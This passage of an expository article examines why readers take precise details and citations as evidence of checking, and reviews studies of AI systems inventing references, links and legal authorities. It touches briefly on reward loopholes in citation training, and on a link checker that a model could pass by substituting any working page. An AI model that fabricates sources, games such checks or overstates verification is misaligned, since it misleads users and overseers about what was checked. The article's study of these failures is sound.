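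Goyal's scoring rule also had a loophole, because the model could have scored higher by citing nothing. An answer without references scored −1, while the model averaged −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best. Yet it kept giving more than seven references per answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already tries occasionally, and this model probably left out references too rarely to learn that doing so scored higher. The same caution applies to the grading argument, since training doesn't always find the behaviour that scores best.

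Goyal used a single training seed and didn't train a copy that earned points for unchecked citations. Without that copy, the experiment can show that a better reward reduces fabrication, but not that a worse one caused it.

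## Why do readers take precise detail as evidence of checking?

When a colleague says that a crash comes from line 412, it is reasonable to assume they have looked at the file. Hardly anyone remembers line numbers, and making one up would be foolish because anyone with the file could check it within seconds. This reasoning works fairly well between people but is much less reliable when readers apply it to an AI system's answer, because a language model can write an exact line number as easily as a vague phrase, whether or not it has read the file.

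### Why the rule works between people

A person normally has to do some work to get an exact detail. Someone who hasn't run the tests can say "the tests look fine", but to say that 147 tests passed, they would have to run them, ask somebody who did, or lie.

Lying with exact details is also risky. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, psychologists who study deception, found that liars tend to give fewer details that an investigator could check, such as a meeting with a named person. Liars still want to sound forthcoming, so they may give many other details. Checkable details are therefore better evidence of honesty than detail in general.

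Conversation also has norms that give exactness a meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice described them as four maxims, which Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, summarise roughly as follows:

- *Quality*: say only what you know to be true and accurate.
- *Quantity*: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- *Relation*: say only what is relevant to the conversation.
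- *Manner*: be easy to understand, and no more complicated than necessary.

People often break these maxims, but listeners interpret what they hear assuming that the speaker is trying to follow them. When a colleague mentions line 412, listeners infer from the maxim of quality that the colleague knows it is line 412, and from the maxims of quantity and relation that the exact line matters.

Listeners can infer unstated facts from how precise a number is. In a pilot study, Zhang and Schwarz asked 45 people about two reports of a marathon. One gave the winner's time as 2 hours 48 minutes, and the other as 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Most of them (82%) thought the second report was more likely to convey that the runner-up had finished close behind. Neither report mentioned the runner-up, but there would be little reason to give hundredths of a second if the winner was minutes ahead.

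Precise estimates are a little more accurate than round ones. In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) showed 40 people a list of 40 facts with four-digit answers, none of which ended in a zero. After a two-minute break, each person answered questions about 20 of the facts from memory. An answer's precision depended on how many zeros it ended in, so 3,012 was fully precise and 3,000 was the least precise.

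People rounded about half of their answers, even though they had seen only unrounded ones. The researchers then calculated the correlation between precision and accuracy for each person. The correlation was positive for 29 of the 40 people and averaged 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. An earlier pilot with harder questions found a correlation of 0.51.

The participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With confidence held constant, precision still correlated with accuracy, at an average of 0.18 among people whose precision varied. With precision held constant, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.12. A listener could therefore learn at least as much from how precise an answer is as from asking how confident the speaker is, though both are weak signals of accuracy.

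### What a precise detail is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how far a precise claim should change a reader's mind. The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose a colleague has checked half of the claims they make. They state 90% of the checked claims precisely, but only 20% of the unchecked ones. Out of 200 claims, this gives 90 precise claims with a check behind them and 20 without:

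P(checked | precise) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

Before reading the claim, the reader could only say that there was an even chance of a check. The precision raises this to 82%.

Now suppose another writer also checks half of their claims but states 90% of both the checked and the unchecked ones precisely. Of 200 claims, 180 are precise, and 90 of those were checked. The probability that a precise claim was checked is still 50%, the same as for any of the writer's claims, so the precision is no evidence of checking.

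The quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common precision is among checked claims than among unchecked ones:

| Share of unchecked claims that are precise | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a check behind a precise claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 90% | 1 | 50% |

A reader who is used to the colleague and applies the same rule to the other writer will overestimate the chance that a precise claim was checked by 32 percentage points. The reader also loses vagueness as a useful warning, because the other writer's vague claims still have a 50% chance of having been checked, compared with only 11% for the colleague's.

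Adding more details makes the mistake worse. If each of the colleague's precise details were separate evidence with a ratio of 4.5, three of them would give a combined ratio of about 91 and raise the probability to 99%. This overstates the evidence even for a person, since someone who has checked one detail in a file can easily copy two more from it. For the other writer, each detail has a ratio of 1, so the combined ratio is still 1. If that writer's reply names a function, a line number and a version, it looks much better researched than one that names only the function, but in this example it is no more likely to have been checked.

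When the ratio is 1, a reader's confidence can still reasonably be above or below 50%. A coding agent that reliably runs the test suite deserves a good deal of trust when it reports that tests passed. That trust comes from its record of running tests, and the exact number 147 adds nothing to it.

Real language models probably don't have a ratio of exactly 1 either, because they sometimes leave out details they don't have. In Boudourides's test, gpt-4.1-mini left out most of the DOIs, but all the ones it supplied were wrong, so the presence of an exact DOI was poor evidence that it was correct.

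Some people are equally precise whether or not they know the answer. In the study by Welsh and colleagues, seven of the 40 participants never rounded an answer. Their average error was 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident, though a reader might have assumed they had the best memories. The researchers think they typed more or less random final digits when they weren't sure. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but they illustrate how precision can mislead readers when it doesn't vary with the writer's knowledge.

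### Detailed witnesses and precise advisers

Experiments on testimony suggest that detail can make a person more believable even when it is irrelevant to the main question. Bell and Loftus (1989) gave mock jurors accounts of a criminal case and varied the amount of trivial detail in the eyewitnesses' testimony. The trivial details could influence the verdict, apparently by changing how credible the witnesses seemed.

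Readers have some reason to take precise detail as evidence of checking, since someone who remembers small things about a scene may well have been paying attention to it. However, a correct memory of one thing doesn't guarantee a correct memory of another, and a witness could also fill gaps with plausible details.

Precise numbers have a similar effect when they come from an adviser. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) showed participants answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers had two decimal places, such as 20.85 miles, and others were whole numbers, such as 21 miles. Participants judged the people who gave more precise answers to be more confident.

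The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes a second experiment, similar to the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which people guessed what things cost and could use suggestions from an audience. They preferred advisers who suggested prices like $63 to those who suggested prices like $60. This fits a broader tendency to prefer informative estimates to safe ones.

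In both experiments, the participants had little information besides the digits. They inferred confidence from precision, but confidence is only loosely related to having checked. An adviser could say $63 because they looked up the price or because they felt sure of themselves.

People don't always give extra weight to precision, though. Zhang and Schwarz told 104 people, mostly students, that LeBron James ranked fifth in the NBA for shooting accuracy. Some read that his success rate was 50.2%, and others that it was 50%. They then guessed the rate of another player on the same list.

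For the player ranked eighth, the average guess was 47.3% after the precise figure and 41.0% after the round one. For the player ranked 108th, the averages were 27.9% and 32.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up with 70 students, learning James's rate affected guesses about the 108th player, but its precision made no difference. A tenth of a percentage point might matter when comparing players close in rank, and people evidently ignored it when the players were too far apart for it to matter.

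This pattern is more sensible than a general tendency to trust decimal places, and it suggests why precise details in a technical answer are so persuasive. A line number in a bug report is exactly as precise as the programmer needs, so it doesn't seem out of place.

### A speaker or a procedure?

Taking precise detail as evidence of checking assumes that somebody chose to be precise. A pocket calculator shows one third as 0.33333333, and nobody takes the digits as a sign of care. If readers thought of a chatbot in the same way, they might not infer anything from its exact details.

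Zhang and Schwarz tested this idea with 112 people recruited online, long before the current chatbots. Each read that a DVD drive was on sale for either $29.75 or $30, then estimated what the retailer had paid for it. Half got the price from a major retailer. The others chose three retailers from a list, and a computer program appeared to fetch the prices and average them.

| Source of the price | Average estimate after "$30" | Average estimate after "$29.75" | Effect size (d) |
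|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.2 below the price | $4.7 below the price | 0.82 |
| Computer program | $7.6 below the price | $8.1 below the price | 0.1 |

(The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A value of 0.8 is large.)

People stayed much closer to a precise price than to a round one when the price came from the retailer, but precision made no measurable difference when it came from the program. Zhang and Schwarz conclude that precise numbers influence people more only when listeners assume that a cooperative human chose them. In their earlier work, precision also lost its influence when people thought the speaker was untrustworthy or incompetent.

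With about 28 people in each group, the difference between the retailer and the program only just reached statistical significance. The experiment also measured how strongly a price influenced people's estimates, not whether they believed someone had checked it.

Later studies found that extra numbers can make a computer's advice more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people. Participants predicted things like the total score of a football game, then saw an adviser's prediction. The adviser was a statistical model in ten experiments and a person in two. Some participants saw only the best guess, such as 45 points. Others also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

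In the ten experiments on sport, people were about three percentage points more likely to follow advice if it came with an interval. The effect was in this direction in 11 of the 12 experiments overall, though in several it was too small to be statistically significant. It didn't seem to depend on the quality of the advice. In one experiment, the researchers added random errors to the predictions some participants received, and Gaertig and Simmons found no sign that an interval did less to make people follow these predictions.

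This doesn't directly contradict the result with the DVD drive. The program's extra cents gave people nothing they could use, whereas people can use an interval to judge whether their own guess is reasonable. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people whose guesses fall outside the interval may feel they should defer, and that a forecaster who admits uncertainty seems more credible. Either explanation could apply to a procedure as well as to a speaker, and also to an invented interval, such as the one that *AgentAM* found around a made-up "spatter index".

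In five studies, Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021, *When do you trust AI?*) found that consumers rated information in AI recommendations more highly when it was in a precise format than in an imprecise one, and were more willing to act on it. They attribute the effect to greater trust. So precision can matter even when people know that the source is a machine. This result differs from the earlier experiment's, possibly because the DVD shoppers saw a message about fetching prices and calculating, which explained the digits, while AI recommendations usually come with no such explanation.

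A chatbot also resembles a speaker much more than a price-averaging program does. It answers questions in full sentences, often in the first person, and its answers may include an apology or a claim to have checked something. Grice's maxims describe this kind of exchange, so people probably still apply them to chatbots to some extent.

But a reader who thinks of a chatbot as a procedure can still be misled. The people who got their price from the program inferred nothing from the cents, but they didn't doubt the price. Most familiar programs that display an exact number have calculated it or taken it from a record. A reader who sees a chatbot as a kind of database will therefore expect line 412 to come from the file, while one who sees it as a knowledgeable colleague will expect it to have looked at the file. Both are wrong when the model has generated the number from memory.

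In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) found some evidence that readers don't treat AI text very differently from other text. They showed people identical information, telling some that it came from ordinary web search and others that AI had generated it. Trust was 0.043 points higher for ordinary search on a seven-point scale, and that difference didn't hold up in one of their statistical checks.

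### Detail in AI answers

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of detail in AI answers while keeping their conclusions the same. The 304 participants used a slider to rate how strongly they believed a factual claim or agreed with an opinion, then read an AI-generated response and could change their rating. Responses with little detail had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while detailed responses had at least two of each. The responses also varied in tone, from hesitant to highly confident.

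Detailed responses were more persuasive. When the tone was hesitant, which the group used as its baseline, detail multiplied the odds that a participant would switch sides by about 2.4. The group found no significant evidence that the effect of detail depended on tone. Detail also moved the slider about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale. Participants rated detailed responses as only slightly more influential, at 62 out of 100 compared with 59 for the others.

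A very confident tone had less effect than detail. Compared with a hesitant tone, it moved the slider a little but didn't make people significantly more likely to switch sides. A neutral tone moved the slider and also made people significantly more likely to switch. An answer with enough facts and figures can therefore be persuasive without words like "undoubtedly".

Believing the detailed responses may have been reasonable. The AI was right about every factual claim, and participants' accuracy on these rose from 63% to 80% after they read its answers. More facts and sources are also a legitimate reason to change one's mind. The experiment can't separate their effect from that of precision, because it increased the number of citations, facts and statistics together. To isolate precision, a study would have to compare a phrase like "line 412" with "near the top of the file" and leave everything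 else unchanged.

An orderly style may not be enough by itself to make a chatbot seem reliable. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice* (Su, 2026), a student thesis with 227 participants, compared a sympathetic chatbot with one that gave the same advice in what Su calls a precise style, meaning structured, careful wording with numbered steps rather than more exact facts. The precise style had only a limited effect on how competent and reliable people thought the chatbot was.

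People also sometimes prefer a detailed answer to a better one. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), 21 crowd workers compared pairs of answers to the same question and said which they trusted more. The better answer drew on relevant documents that covered the question well, while the worse one came from a model's memory or from documents that covered only part of it. The workers then saw the same pair again with an explanation of each answer's strengths or weaknesses, such as a list of supporting passages or a warning that the answer had no traceable source.

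The workers trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 with them. The remaining cases include some with no preference. Many workers wrote that they had chosen the worse answer because it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Specific examples often made an answer seem trustworthy, whether or not the examples were factual.

The study is smaller than it sounds, because six of the 21 workers completed every set of questions and so made 180 of the 300 comparisons. Łajewska and Balog also didn't vary specific examples separately, and the evidence for the examples' effect comes from the workers' comments. Still, it is striking that the workers failed to prefer the better answer in 45% of comparisons even after reading accurate descriptions of the other answer's flaws.

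A worker commented that one answer's numbers couldn't be verified without citations, while the other answer's quoted sources looked authoritative. Asking for a source is the right response to an unsupported number, but "looked authoritative" describes how the sources appeared, and the worker may not have checked them.

### Citations that nobody opens

A citation is a specific detail that readers can easily check. This makes it persuasive even to readers who don't check it, because they may assume that nobody would give a false reference that is so easy to expose.

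Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people put ten questions of their own to ChatGPT and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one or five. Some got web pages that matched the answer, and others got pages that the experiment had found for other people's questions. In March 2024, when the experiment took place, the average ratings were:

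| Citations per answer | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation therefore raised trust by about 0.4 points, and four more made no significant difference.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random. In their statistical model, including citations adds 0.39 points to trust and making them random subtracts 0.27, for a net increase of about 0.13. On its own, this is weak evidence that random citations raise trust.

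But the 0.27-point penalty is hard to explain. Participants saw only a number in square brackets, and they had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. For the other 90%, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one. If the penalty came entirely from people who noticed the wrong address, their ratings would have had to fall by almost three points. But when people checked the random citations, they still gave the answers an average rating of 7.55.

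Most of the penalty is probably a chance difference between the groups. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes such differences look more reliable than they are. More plausibly, a random citation raises trust about as much as a relevant one until somebody looks at it.

People trusted answers less when they checked the citations. If the citations they checked were random, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. However, participants chose what to check, so checking may not have caused the lower trust. They may have checked answers they already doubted, which is Ding and colleagues' main interpretation. Just seeing a citation's web address counted as a check. Finding a random citation didn't make people trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

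Li and Aral's much larger experiment supports the idea that false citations work about as well as real ones. Its 4,927 participants, chosen to represent American adults, read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Some saw answers with reference links. Some of these links, chosen at random, were valid, and the rest were broken, invalid or made up.

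References raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. The difference in trust between valid and invalid references was 0.021 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants were also more willing to share answers with references, whether or not the links were valid. The effect was larger for people without a college degree and for those who had never worked in technology.

The increase of 0.091 points is small, and it was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions. Many participants may already have had firm views on subjects like gun control. A reference could matter more for a technical question the reader knows nothing about. The experiment does clearly show that readers gave no less credit to links that led nowhere, even though they could click on them.

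Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting of the AI's less certain passages, which lowered trust by 0.157 points, more than references raised it. Gaertig and Simmons had found that a confidence interval made advice slightly more persuasive, so the way a system shows uncertainty seems to matter a lot, possibly because an interval gives the reader more numbers to work with, while an orange highlight only gives a warning.

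### Readers who do notice

People who vote on AI answers can show the same bias. *Search Arena* (2025) studied votes from the platform of the same name, where users choose between answers from models that can search the web. Citations that supported the attached claim raised an answer's chances of being preferred, with a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations raised them almost as much, at 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

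Developers can use votes like these to train models. A model that learned from them would gain almost as much from an irrelevant citation as from a supporting one, much as it would from the simple grader that Naboulsi built to count sources. (Developers can also use AI judges in place of people, but extra detail can mislead those as well.)

Researchers seem to judge citations more carefully than other readers do. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers to scientific questions, found that its users clearly preferred relevant citations that matched the claims, and that the number of citations influenced them less than it did users of *Search Arena*.

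Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, later examined 12,249 of the *SciArena* comparisons, from 102 researchers. After controlling for other differences between the answers, such as length, content and number of different sources cited, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. Citing a more varied set of sources raised it by 1.8 points, so the 102 researchers may have disliked seeing the same few papers cited repeatedly.

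In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that annotators with PhD-level expertise marked answers down when the numbered citations didn't match the reference list, a mistake readers can see without opening any source. The experts had access to the sources in both sets, but their votes don't show how often they read them.

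## Do search and supplied sources stop the invention?

Search makes invented details much rarer, but it doesn't stop them. When language models with web search wrote bibliography entries, they still invented nearly 2% of the fields. In another test, between 3% and 13% of the web links that such systems cited had apparently never existed. The systems also commonly leave out details or cite real sources that don't support the claim.

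### How grounded generation works

In *grounded generation*, a model writes its answer from documents or tool results placed in front of it. (Engineers often call the version with a search step RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation.) Suppose a user asks when a software library dropped support for an old version of Python. A system with web search typically takes four steps:

1. *Query*: the model turns the question into search terms.
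2. *Retrieval*: a search engine returns the passages that match best. Some engines look for the same words, others for a similar meaning.
3. *Prompt*: the software adds these passages to the model's input, usually with a label or web address for each.
4. *Writing*: the model writes the answer with the passages in view.

The passages make the right version number much more likely, but usually nothing forces the model to copy it from them. An unobserved detail can therefore still enter in several ways:

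- The model answers from memory. In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a comparison of legal research tools, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a judgment or law and then answered from its own knowledge.
- It blends two pages. Many papers have both a preprint and a journal version, and a model may combine the year of one with the DOI of the other.
- It retypes a value wrongly, like the web agent that had an abstract on its screen and turned a 2.8% improvement into 6.2%.
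- It attaches a real source to the wrong claim. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, describe an answer in which Westlaw AI wrongly stated that Alaska can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits. It pointed to unrelated sections of the law.

Some systems also write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, in which case the sources can't have informed the answer.

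### Bibliography entries written with search

For *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, two researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the bibliography entries of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each request gave only the title and one or two authors, and all three models could search the web. The researchers then checked up to nine fields per entry, including the journal, year, page numbers and DOI.

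The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Most of the errors were omissions:

| Result | Share of fields |
|---|---|
| Correct | 83.6% |
| Missing | 10.1% |
| Partly correct | 3.5% |
| Fabricated | 1.8% |
| Taken from another paper or the wrong version | 1.0% |

Even the 1.8% is probably too high, because a language model assigned the labels in doubtful cases, and a person who rechecked a sample agreed with only 98 of its 158 "fabricated" labels. Most disagreements were about entries that gave the wrong type of publication. On the other hand, the author field counted as correct if the first author's surname was right. When the researchers required every surname to match, the field's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, so fewer than half of the entries may be right in every detail.

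The errors cluster in particular entries. If they fell on fields at random, with an 83.6% chance of getting each of the nine fields right, about 20% of entries would be perfect (0.836⁹). The actual share is two and a half times as high. Some papers are harder than others, but that explains only part of the clustering. Among recent papers, the models got 65% of fields right, which would make about 2% of entries perfect by chance, but 23% to 39% were.

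The researchers describe two error patterns. In one, a single detail is wrong in an otherwise good entry, such as the title or the issue number. Of the 1,372 entries with errors, 895 had only one or two wrong fields. In the other, the author, year and journal are wrong together, and the DOI is nearly always wrong too. When the journal was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98% of the time.

The researchers take this second pattern as a sign that the model retrieved the wrong paper, but most of the badly damaged entries are probably incomplete or muddled records of the right one. By the researchers' count, only 14 entries had three or more fields from another paper, while 463 had three or more errors of mixed kinds.

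### Why recent papers are harder

Accuracy depended heavily on how well known a paper was:

| Field | Popular papers | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| Author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Page numbers | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |

The researchers attribute the 27.7-point drop from popular to recent papers to the models' reliance on memory. They say a model often finds the right paper but then rebuilds the entry from memory instead of copying it from the page. The models searched for 97.4% of the entries, so a failure to search doesn't explain the drop. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, which fits the researchers' explanation because models without search often get those wrong too.

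However, the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they can't tell from the search tools whether a field came from a page or from memory. New papers are also harder to find. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those published in 2026. Its knowledge ended in October 2024, before either group was published, so memory can't explain the difference. Search engines had probably not indexed the newest papers yet.

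The drop was 38.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 9.7 for Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that better search can remove much of it. Newer models have since replaced all three systems, so these figures describe early 2026.

### Looking up the record

A publisher's record already contains the correct fields, so a program can fetch the record instead of having a model generate the fields from memory. The researchers built a small tool, clibib, to do this. Given a DOI or another identifier, it returns the matching record from a service that draws on several bibliographic databases. It can also search by title, but less reliably.

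They tried it in two ways. In the one-stage version, the model searched the web, decided when to call clibib and wrote the entry in one session. In the two-stage version, the model first wrote an entry using web search alone. A program then fetched the record, and the model, now without tools, compared its entry with the record field by field.

| Share of fields correct | Web search only | One stage | Two stages |
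|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

With two stages, the share of entries that were right in every field rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The two-stage process introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for the one-stage version. The researchers' explanation is that a model does better when it only has to compare two entries than when it has to search, choose and write at the same time.

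That is plausible, but the comparison favours the two-stage version in two other ways. Its program appears to have taken each paper's web address or DOI from the benchmark's own data, while the one-stage models had to find the identifier themselves. The one-stage models also rewrote every entry from scratch, so some of the 4.8% may be ordinary variation between attempts. A user who supplies only a title may not get the full gain.

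A lookup also can't help if the database has no record. In the one-stage test, about 11% of lookups found nothing, rising to 14.7% for recent papers, where the models most needed help.

### Links that never existed

Anyone can test a web address by opening it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers to 100 research questions. The answers came from eight models with web search and two deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report.

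A program requested each address. If the page didn't open, the program looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive that has saved web pages for decades. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there was no copy, the group classified the link as hallucinated.

| System | Links that didn't open | Links with no archived copy either |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
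| OpenAI's deep research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The number of dead links is a poor measure of how many links a model invented. OpenAI's agent gave more dead links than Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search, but most of the agent's dead links had once worked.

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight search models. This is weak evidence about deep research in general, because Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than the average search model did. Gemini's agent cited about 113 links per question, so a typical report contained around 15 that had apparently never existed.

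A system with search can't invent a link if it can cite only documents from a fixed collection or pages it has visited. But commercial systems may let the model write the address itself. Rao and colleagues suspect that a model sometimes blends the patterns of several retrieved addresses into a new one, but they couldn't check this because the companies don't reveal how their systems work.

The archive test counts a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. It can also miss an invented address, because some sites return a normal-looking page for any address. And it can't distinguish an address that a model made up from a real one that it copied with a wrong character. For GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models, none of the dead links had an archived copy. The group considers this consistent with invention, but copying errors would produce the same result.

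Some sites also refuse requests from programs. The group didn't count those links as dead. When it opened a sample of them in a real browser, 99.7% led to a working site, though often to a paywall or a block page.

A larger part of the study covered 168,021 links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and 8.2% of those links didn't open. The group took them from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers, so the figure mainly describes the pages that search returned and isn't a measure of how often models invent links.

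### Checking links before answering

Rao and colleagues also gave those three models a tool called urlhealth, which runs the same kind of test on a link and labels it live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown. On 435 questions, the models could check their own links and replace the bad ones before finishing.

| Model | Links that didn't open, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
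| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These are large improvements for a tool with 83 lines of code, but the final figures leave out the links labelled unknown, which made up 10% to 20% of the total. In a browser check of similar links, 11% were dead. If the same is true here, between 1% and 3% of the links still didn't work.

A model also has to act on the tool's labels. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links failed.

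The tool doesn't check the page's content, so a model could pass the test by replacing a broken link with any page that opens, even one unrelated to the claim.

### Legal research tools

Legal research tools search large collections of real cases and laws, so they should rarely invent a source. Their errors show what can still go wrong when real sources are available. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a preregistered evaluation in which commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, though some had been marketed as hallucination-free. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

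The evaluation took place in spring 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the evaluation's results because they appear to come from older versions of the products.

Later tests have had mixed results. Afane and colleagues asked Westlaw's and Lexis's tools for comparing state laws 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw AI reported 596 provisions that were absent from the answer key, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions in the key.

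STARA, a specialised tool that some of the same researchers had helped build, scored 83%. When the group checked STARA's apparent mistakes, they found that many were omissions in the answer key, which government lawyers had compiled by hand. Correcting for these raised STARA's score to 92%. The group didn't recheck the commercial tools' answers, so those tools' scores may be somewhat too low. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the group had to cut most of the context.

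Other tools did better on more varied questions. Vals AI tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT in July 2025 on 200 questions about American law. All four scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and higher overall than a group of lawyers working without generative AI. The three legal products scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on citing valid, relevant sources. But none of the market leaders took part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

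A system with a low error rate per claim can still produce many answers with errors if its answers are long. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems on the GDPR and a French-language civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. GPT-5 with keyword search did best overall, with only 1.5% of its claims about the GDPR unsupported or contradicted. But its answers contained about 18 claims each, so one answer in five still had an error.

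These results don't show whether the tools are improving. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that studies of legal AI measure different tasks, and that each covers particular products at one point in time.

Demir's own test, from October 2026, covers the newest models and shows what can happen when retrieval misses the right source. Each question gave a passage from a court opinion that cited an earlier case, along with five possible *holdings* (statements of what the earlier case decided). The model had to choose the right one or answer that none applied. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

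Six language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so least often and GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the six, most often. The others included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. These are mostly small, cheap models, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger systems may do better. But a model that receives five plausible passages and no correct one can easily cite the closest match.

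### What a working link shows

A working link shows that a page exists at that address today. It is weak evidence that the system retrieved the page, because a model can also reproduce the address of a well-known source from its training data. GPT-5 wrote 49 bibliography entries, nearly all for popular papers, without searching, and got 85.1% of their fields right.

A working link also doesn't show that the page supports the claim. In the 2024 evaluation of legal tools, one question asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. Lexis+ AI answered by citing *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but a different judge wrote the opinion.

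Such errors reach the courts. One public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and Demir counts 933 of them in which someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Even a source that contains the claim may not justify it. In law, a later court may have overruled the cited decision, or the decision may not apply in the state where the case is being heard. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that a test of legal AI should check whether the cited authority justifies the claim for the relevant court and date.

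Tests of research agents in other fields have a similar gap. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey, no current benchmark follows the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability.

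## How is it measured whether a source supports a detail?

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading both and comparing them, which takes longer than checking that a link opens. Researchers usually divide an AI system's answer into sentences or single facts, compare each with its cited source, and report the share that the source supports. In tests of web-searching systems since 2025, that share has ranged from under 20% to over 90%, partly because the systems differ and partly because researchers count differently. Language models now do most of the comparing. They rarely accept a source on the wrong subject, but they often accept the wrong page of the right source.

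### What counts as support

"Support" could mean anything from covering the same subject to proving the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposed a stricter test that several later studies use. A statement s is *attributable to identified sources* if the system supplies a source P with it and an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s".

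In their main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system answers, "he was 25 years old". The reader first has to use the conversation to complete the statement: George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Suppose the source is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but the reader can work it out from the dates, so the statement counts as supported.

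How much inference to allow between a source and a claim is a matter of judgement. For example, a page that gives the lengths of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes might or might not count as support for the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The lengths add up to 558, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three lengths are for the cinema versions.

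The test deliberately doesn't cover truth. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment.

### Scoring by sentence

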